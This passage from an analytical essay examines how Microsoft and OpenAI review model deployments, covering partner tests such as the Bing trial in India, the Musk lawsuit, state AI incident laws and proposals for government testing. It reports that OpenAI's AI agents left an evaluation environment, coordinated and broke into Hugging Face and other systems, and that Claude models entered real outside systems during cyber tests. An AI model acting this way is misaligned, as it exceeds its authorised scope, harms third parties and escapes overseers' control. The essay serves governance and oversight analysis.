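Microsoft also tests some of OpenAI's models before selling them. In 2024 its AI Red Team, which works independently of the product teams, examined every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service. These tests were serious, and perhaps more thorough than the DSB's reading of documents. But the testers worked for the company about to sell the models, while the DSB at least gave OpenAI's staff a part in Microsoft's decisions.

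### Microsoft's framework

The current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, covers five dangerous abilities: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, doing expert tasks without supervision, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale. Staff first give a model standard tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If it does well enough to cause concern, they test it more closely and rate the danger as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce its rating to medium before Microsoft can release it. If no safeguard is good enough, Microsoft promises to pause.

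The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or people they choose, make the final decision. They receive the test results and a written case that the safeguards are adequate and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft's directors appear only in a general sentence about "board oversight". According to the transparency report, a committee of the board hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders, but Microsoft doesn't promise to tell the directors about individual releases.

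The framework seems to leave out most models that Microsoft gets from another company. Microsoft runs the first tests on such a model only if it has "substantially" fine-tuned it, which means using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Companies usually need far less to adapt a model to a product. Microsoft's refinement of GPT-4 for Bing, if it happened as outsiders believe, would probably have fallen well below that threshold.

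This exclusion is reasonable if OpenAI has already tested the model for the same dangers, but less so for an unfinished model, which Microsoft may start using before OpenAI completes its tests.

Microsoft's general rules, the Responsible AI Standard, do apply to products that contain other companies' models. They would also deal with behaviour like Sydney's better than the framework would. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversations with AI systems that remember users, and requires teams to keep these systems from acting too much like a person and to protect users from emotional entanglement. A reviewer applying it would presumably have objected to Sydney declaring its love for a journalist.

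There is good evidence that Microsoft now reviews some products before limited releases. In May 2026, it opened Copilot Health, a chatbot for medical questions, to selected adults in the United States. It first put the chatbot through a special review for high-risk uses, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. But Microsoft chose this example for its own report, and a medical chatbot is an obvious candidate for extra care, so an ordinary search experiment may get much less attention.

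### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its own *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has made available outside the company. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it classes an incident as severe if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for the release process, in which OpenAI's executives decide and its directors can intervene.

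OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives material changes to the framework, but the framework does not say that the committee is told about each deployment. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also see these changes, because they oversee the risks for the purposes of EU law. The framework does not mention limited tests or cloud partners. OpenAI says it will update its safety report on a model covered by EU law if it has good reason to think that changes in the model's use have materially increased the risk. A partner's new product might be such a change, but OpenAI would need to know about the product to update the report.

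Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that the older document committed OpenAI to stop developing a model with critical abilities, and made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The new framework includes neither commitment. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its work on the most serious risks. The critics' concern is still fair, because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, and OpenAI may find it easier to abandon commitments that appear only in the old one.

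The Preparedness Framework was also out of date by September 2026, as OpenAI had not revised it for 17 months despite promising a review at least once a year. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security, after early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also promised to update the framework.

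### A test on 1 per cent of users

Suppose OpenAI has given Microsoft an unreleased model, and a team at Bing wants to test it on 1 per cent of Bing's users in one country. If Bing has 20 million users there, the test will reach 200,000 of them. The table shows how the two companies' published rules apply to the team's request.

| Step | Consent or notice | Status under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
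| OpenAI delivers the model to Microsoft | Consent of OpenAI's safety committee | Optional: the committee can block the delivery, but nobody has to ask it |
| The Bing team submits its plan | Consent of Microsoft's reviewers | Required for a release, unstated for a small experiment |
| Microsoft tests for dangerous abilities | Consent of Microsoft's executives | Required only if Microsoft has retrained the model heavily |
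| Both companies review the plan | Consent of the DSB | Required under the 2021 process, unstated in 2026 |
| Microsoft tells OpenAI about the test | Notice to OpenAI's staff | Unstated |
| OpenAI reviews the model for this use | Consent of OpenAI's executives | Required if OpenAI counts the test as its own deployment, otherwise unstated |
| The news reaches the directors | Notice to either company's board | Unstated |
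| The test begins | Notice to the users | Unstated for a test of this kind |
| Users complain | Notice to OpenAI | Unstated for a model inside Bing |

Microsoft's own reviewers are the people most likely to stop the test. If the Bing team argued that Bing has already passed its review and that a new model is only an update, its argument would be weaker now than in 2022. In 2024 Microsoft saw more teams submit plans to replace the model in an existing product, so at least some of them understood that a new model needs a new review.

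Microsoft treats gradual launches as a safety measure, and usually they are. When it built a chatbot to answer customers' questions on its websites, it used staged launches and A/B tests, in which different groups of users see different versions, so that it could pause or reverse a change. But a team used to thinking of a small test as a precaution may not realize that the test itself needs approval.

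Microsoft's rules about contacting the original developer do not fit this case well. They are in the Deployer Chapter, a new part of the Responsible AI Standard that applies when Microsoft offers a complete application made by another company. Under that chapter, staff pass on incidents and feedback to the developer "where appropriate". Bing is Microsoft's own application even when OpenAI made the model inside it, so a different chapter applies, and Microsoft's published summary of it doesn't mention a duty to tell the model's developer about a test.

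It is still unclear whether the test counts as an OpenAI deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group would decide this only if someone asked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model that the public uses in Bing before OpenAI has launched it does not clearly belong in any of these categories.

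OpenAI's safety committee could act if it heard about the test in time. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, he said nobody had resisted. The committee has therefore used its power, although Kolter's reported testimony does not identify the models or the reasons. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's authority covers safety "across all of OpenAI", which does not include Microsoft.

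Under the published rules, Microsoft could run the test with only its own approval. The private contracts may be stricter, for example by requiring OpenAI's written consent before Microsoft shows anyone an unreleased model. In that case, OpenAI's staff would hear about the test even if its directors did not.

If Amazon wanted to run the same test, Microsoft might have more say than OpenAI's directors, who have no published right to be told about it. OpenAI's products have to appear first on Azure, and Microsoft could argue that a public test on Amazon's cloud breaks that rule. Microsoft would have a commercial reason to find out about the test and possibly a contractual right to complain.

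### Whether looser contracts help the directors

The case for looser contracts is that they make it easier for OpenAI's directors to refuse a partner. In 2023 OpenAI had only Microsoft to rely on, but today it could lose one distributor and still have others. Amazon's money also makes it less likely that a cash shortage will force OpenAI to accept a bad term.

Microsoft has also become less dependent on OpenAI. It now makes its own general-purpose model, MAI-Thinking-1, which it released as a public preview in August 2026. If OpenAI threatened to withhold its next model, Microsoft could offer customers its own, though it might not be as good. Amazon can already sell Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's freedom to choose its partners therefore gives it less bargaining power than it would if those partners had no other models to sell.

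More distributors also mean more people who can start a test without telling OpenAI, since each distributor has its own product teams and its own idea of what counts as a release. Several companies examining the same model might find more faults than one would, but this helps only if they tell one another what they find. Microsoft reported in its account of 2024 that attackers often exploit differences between the safety systems of different AI products. A dangerous model is therefore only as safe as the least careful product that contains it, and without a joint review, nobody is responsible for comparing the products.

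For tests like the one in India, the danger of unreviewed deployments seems greater than the benefit of independence. OpenAI's directors stayed silent in 2022 because they did not know about the test, not because they were afraid of losing Microsoft. Having more partners does not keep directors informed, and it gives the committee's part-time members more companies to watch. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help those members oversee the business.

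Looser contracts would help if OpenAI used its new bargaining power to require notice. Every distribution agreement could include a clause obliging the partner to tell OpenAI before it shows an unreleased model to any member of the public, and OpenAI could send each notice to the safety committee. A partner would give up little except some secrecy about its plans. OpenAI could most easily get the clause from a new distributor that does not yet have its models. Microsoft has less reason to accept it because its licence already runs to 2032, but it has agreed to revise its contract at least three times since the start of 2025.

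## 2026: Court rulings, tests that reached outside systems, and new duties to report

A contract clause requiring notice of tests would help only if OpenAI enforced it against a company it depends on. In 2026, outsiders tried other ways to hold the companies accountable. A jury heard Musk's claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, California sued OpenAI over a security test that went badly wrong, and state laws on AI incidents began to take effect.

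### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's property. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* lists the three claims that went to trial. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and said he did so on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for everyone's benefit. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking that condition by moving the lab's staff and intellectual property into a company. The second claim, unjust enrichment, was that they and OpenAI had profited from this. The third was that Microsoft had aided the breach.

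The claim against Microsoft was the most important one for other partnerships. To win it, Musk had to prove the breach and show that Microsoft knew about it and gave real help. If he had won, any firm funding a charity-controlled lab would have had reason to check that the charity's directors had examined the deal properly. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

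On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, all nine jurors agreed in less than two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Under the verdict form, they therefore skipped every remaining question, including those about Microsoft, according to Exlitem's *Jury rejects tech trust lawsuit over time limits*. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise. She accepted it at once and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, because "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

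The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had breached one, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped them. The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should prevent him from winning. Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

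The verdict is no guide to the safety reviews either, because Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from offering evidence about AI safety or arguing about it at length. She also would not let them answer jurors' questions on the subject. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". So the dismissal is no reason to doubt Rosie Campbell's testimony about the India test or the former directors' testimony about Altman.

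Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, but it is unclear whether he has done so. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would find an appeal difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on such questions. If Musk did win, the most likely result would be another trial about his donations.

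A suit of this kind is a poor way to police a partner's tests. Musk could bring it because he had been a donor, and could afford it because he was extremely rich. A user who argued with Sydney in November 2022 had neither advantage. The suit did put under oath people who otherwise had little reason to talk, and outsiders learned about the missing review in India largely as a side effect of the case.

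### Skipping the review of a safe model

Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, Musk's nonprofit expert, to assume that Altman had skipped a review before releasing GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer told the jury that skipping a review is a failure even if the model later proves safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission, he said, its board should not tolerate such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported.

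A good argument for this position is that nobody knows the result of a review before it takes place. If a harmless outcome excused skipping one, managers would skip reviews whenever they felt confident, and overconfident managers are the ones who most need checking. Schizer's rule applied only to something that "needs to be subject to safety review", so a company can still exempt minor changes, provided that it decides on the exemptions in advance and not when a launch is due. This answers the objection that some reviews are a waste of time, which Altman might have made about GPT-4 Turbo.

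Microsoft skipped a required review for the India test, so Schizer's standard fits that case better than the one he was asked about, GPT-4 Turbo, which probably did go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). But Schizer was describing what a board should demand of its own chief executive, and OpenAI's directors had no such authority over Microsoft.

### Who authorised the 2026 security tests

In July 2026, a test that OpenAI ran itself affected companies that had never agreed to take part. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into others' systems, including those of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

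On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff traced it to the agents. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. It is not public who had authorised the evaluation, or whether the on-call staff consulted any executive, the Safety Advisory Group or a director before letting it continue. No partner has publicly said that it approved the test or knew about it beforehand.

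It is also not public when OpenAI's directors first heard of the problem. On 24 July a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. The committee was therefore involved within four weeks of the first alert, and may have learned of the incident much sooner. The statement concerns the investigation, not the decision to keep the test running.

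On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the 27 June decision and 19 July, when five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to the company's account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

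The independent investigators studied how the agents behaved during the worst week, but not how OpenAI's staff responded to the first warning. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that embarrassing decision in its own report. Still, an independent account of 27 June would have been more useful for judging the company's oversight than another account of the agents.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic criticised the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

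Whoever authorised those tests had agreed to a simulation, which may have been sensible, but the approval did not cover what took place. It is not publicly known who gave it, or when Anthropic's directors, their safety and risk committee or the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust learned of the incidents.

Microsoft meant to put its chatbot in front of people in India, while the testers at OpenAI and Anthropic did not mean to involve outsiders in the 2026 tests. Most review procedures would therefore have missed the 2026 tests for a different reason. OpenAI's published rules concentrate on external deployments and major releases, and an internal evaluation is neither. A rule that sent every test on real users to the directors would have caught the India test but none of the 2026 tests. A better rule would probably require companies to ask whether a test could affect anyone outside the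 company if it went wrong, and to have somebody check the answer before the test starts.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from OpenAI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

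Much may depend on the word "foreseeable". OpenAI called the break-in in July "an unprecedented incident", which suggests that the company could hardly have foreseen it. The 27 June alert supports California's case because it shows that the company knew its agents were misbehaving before the worst of the attack. It does not settle the matter, because the activity may have looked strange but contained to staff, and a court would have to decide what a careful company would have concluded from it.

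The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. That is wrong if it means the public could use the model, because the agents were in an evaluation. The states' complaint about weak safeguards doesn't depend on a public release, since an internal test that breaks into other companies is serious enough to support it.

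Bonta has a stake in the outcome too, because OpenAI's safety committee was among his conditions for the 2025 restructuring. The break-in might mean that the committee failed, or that managers never brought it the decision that mattered, and his suit could help show which. If the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence, California can ask for minutes, messages and briefing papers that would show when the directors first learned of the incident. An early settlement might keep all those records private.

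The state is in a better position than Musk in some respects. It sued within about four months, so it is unlikely to be too late, and an attorney general doesn't need to have donated anything. But a suit over a lab's own test is only a partial precedent for suits over partners' tests. To challenge the India test, California would have had to sue Microsoft, which is based in Washington State, over the treatment of users on another continent.

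### What three states require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals it, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade supervision.

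A rude chatbot falls far short of this. GPT-4 might not even have met the law's threshold for model size, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about a fifth of the required computing power.

SB 53's publication rules come closer to covering partnerships. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, and deployment includes making the model available to another company for use. If the law had existed in 2022 and covered GPT-4, OpenAI might have had to publish a report when it supplied the model to Microsoft. However, the law exempts models supplied mainly for development or evaluation, and the companies could have argued that a trial in one country qualified.

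The whistleblower rules in SB 53 might do more to inform directors than its incident reports. The rules bar developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. The board can then learn of problems without relying on the chief executive or, as with the India test, on an employee happening to mention them. But the protection covers only concerns about the developer's own conduct, and an employee who thought that Microsoft had skipped a review of a fairly harmless model might not have qualified.

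Large developers must also publish their safety rules, so outsiders can compare the rules with what the companies do. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the California law with its model GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI in 2022 would have been much too small to be covered. The law appears to have no whistleblower rules of its own, so employees would have to rely on general employment law.

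Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

An audit could have exposed the India test if the auditor had compared the models OpenAI supplied to Microsoft with those the DSB had reviewed. But an annual audit might well have come after the new Bing launched worldwide in February 2023.

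| Duty | Who owes it | Would it have exposed the India test? |
|---|---|---|
| California: incident reports within 15 days | The developer | No, the harm was too slight |
| California: whistleblower protection and quarterly reports to directors | The developer | Possibly, if an employee's concern had qualified |
| New York: incident reports within 72 hours | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | No, the harm was too slight and OpenAI too small |
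| Illinois: annual independent audits from 2028 | Large developers | Possibly, but probably months later |

These duties fall on the lab as the model's developer, even when a partner runs the test. Microsoft now trains its own models and is probably a developer too, but that makes it responsible for reporting only on its own models, not on OpenAI's. If a partner's test of an OpenAI model led to someone's death, OpenAI would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering it, but the 15 days might not begin if the partner didn't tell OpenAI. State lawmakers could fix this by placing the same duty on whichever company makes the model available to the public.

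### The case for government testing

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, told the court that the failure of OpenAI's internal governance was a reason for stronger regulation. She said that if "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions" while the public good is at stake, "that's very suboptimal". She had an interest in blaming the system, because she and her colleagues had handled the firing badly. But her experience supports the argument. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft overturned the board's decision, and they could not have done the same to a regulator with the power to fine both companies.

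A regulator would still depend on the companies for much of its information, as the directors did, but it can demand documents from both a lab and its partner and penalise either for false answers.

In the United States, government testing of new models is still voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order in June set up a review before release but deliberately avoided a licensing system. In September, at President Trump's urging, executives from six AI companies agreed to safety standards that he called "morally binding". Microsoft, Google and xAI have also agreed to let US and British government institutes test their models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

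On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law requiring such testing. "Self-regulation, while vital, seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more dangerous, he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). He wanted Congress to give an agency the kind of authority that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over medicines. Under such a law, the government could halt the release of a model it judged too dangerous, and Smith hoped for one in the first half of 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*.

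Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes government tests before release only for models at the "true frontier". Depending on the results, officials could ask for more information, require safeguards or monitoring, set conditions on deployment, or, as a last resort, restrict a company's access to computing power. Companies would have to report serious incidents and would have legal protection when they shared near misses and warning signs. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was one such warning sign, and the complaints from India might have been another.

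The plan also covers firms other than labs. Microsoft argues that cloud providers, developers and the companies that deploy models each see different risks and control different safeguards. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, quotes Smith's remark that the industry "has created a system that no one within it controls". The remark fairly describes the India test. One of Microsoft's remedies, making cloud providers check who their customers are, would not have helped in that test because Microsoft was using its own cloud.

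### Objections to Microsoft's plan

Microsoft may want rules that only large companies can afford. It would like the government to build on standards the industry already uses, and the labs that train the most advanced models would bear most of the cost of testing. But Microsoft sells those labs' models, so delays would cost it money too. Smith had also called for licensing in 2023. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like Microsoft, which would be an odd proposal if self-interest were his only motive.

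Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that smaller developers do not face rules they cannot meet. But the exemption leaves a large gap. If government testers stopped a lab from releasing a model with a dangerous skill, an open-weight model might later have the same skill, and nobody could recall it.

A more serious worry is that officials would use the power to halt releases for reasons other than safety. Critics already say that the Trump administration's policy resembles licensing without clear rules, and Fortune reported that officials had used export controls against Anthropic when they could not get its voluntary cooperation. A law with published standards and a right to challenge decisions in court would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, but one that gave them a vague power to stop anything "too dangerous" would give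 them even more leverage over AI labs.

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, which suggests another difficulty. A compulsory test before release would have come too late to prevent them, and more testing gives models more chances to escape. Testers working for the UK government also reported an incident with a Claude model. Microsoft wants limits on some kinds of development as well as on release, and an external "safety brake" that can shut down the most dangerous systems. These precautions would partly address the problem, but they would have to apply to the government's own tests too.

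Whether the law covered tests run by partners would depend on how Congress defined "release", since Microsoft's engineers may not have thought of the India test as one. Smith's comparison with medicines points to a stricter rule. In the United States, a drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tries a new drug on people, the FDA can stop the trial, and participants must normally consent. A similar law for AI would cover limited tests as well as full launches, and users would have to know about the tests. But drug companies can run trials abroad without going to the FDA first, so if Congress copied that exception too, Microsoft could still have tested GPT-4 in India without asking a U.S. regulator.
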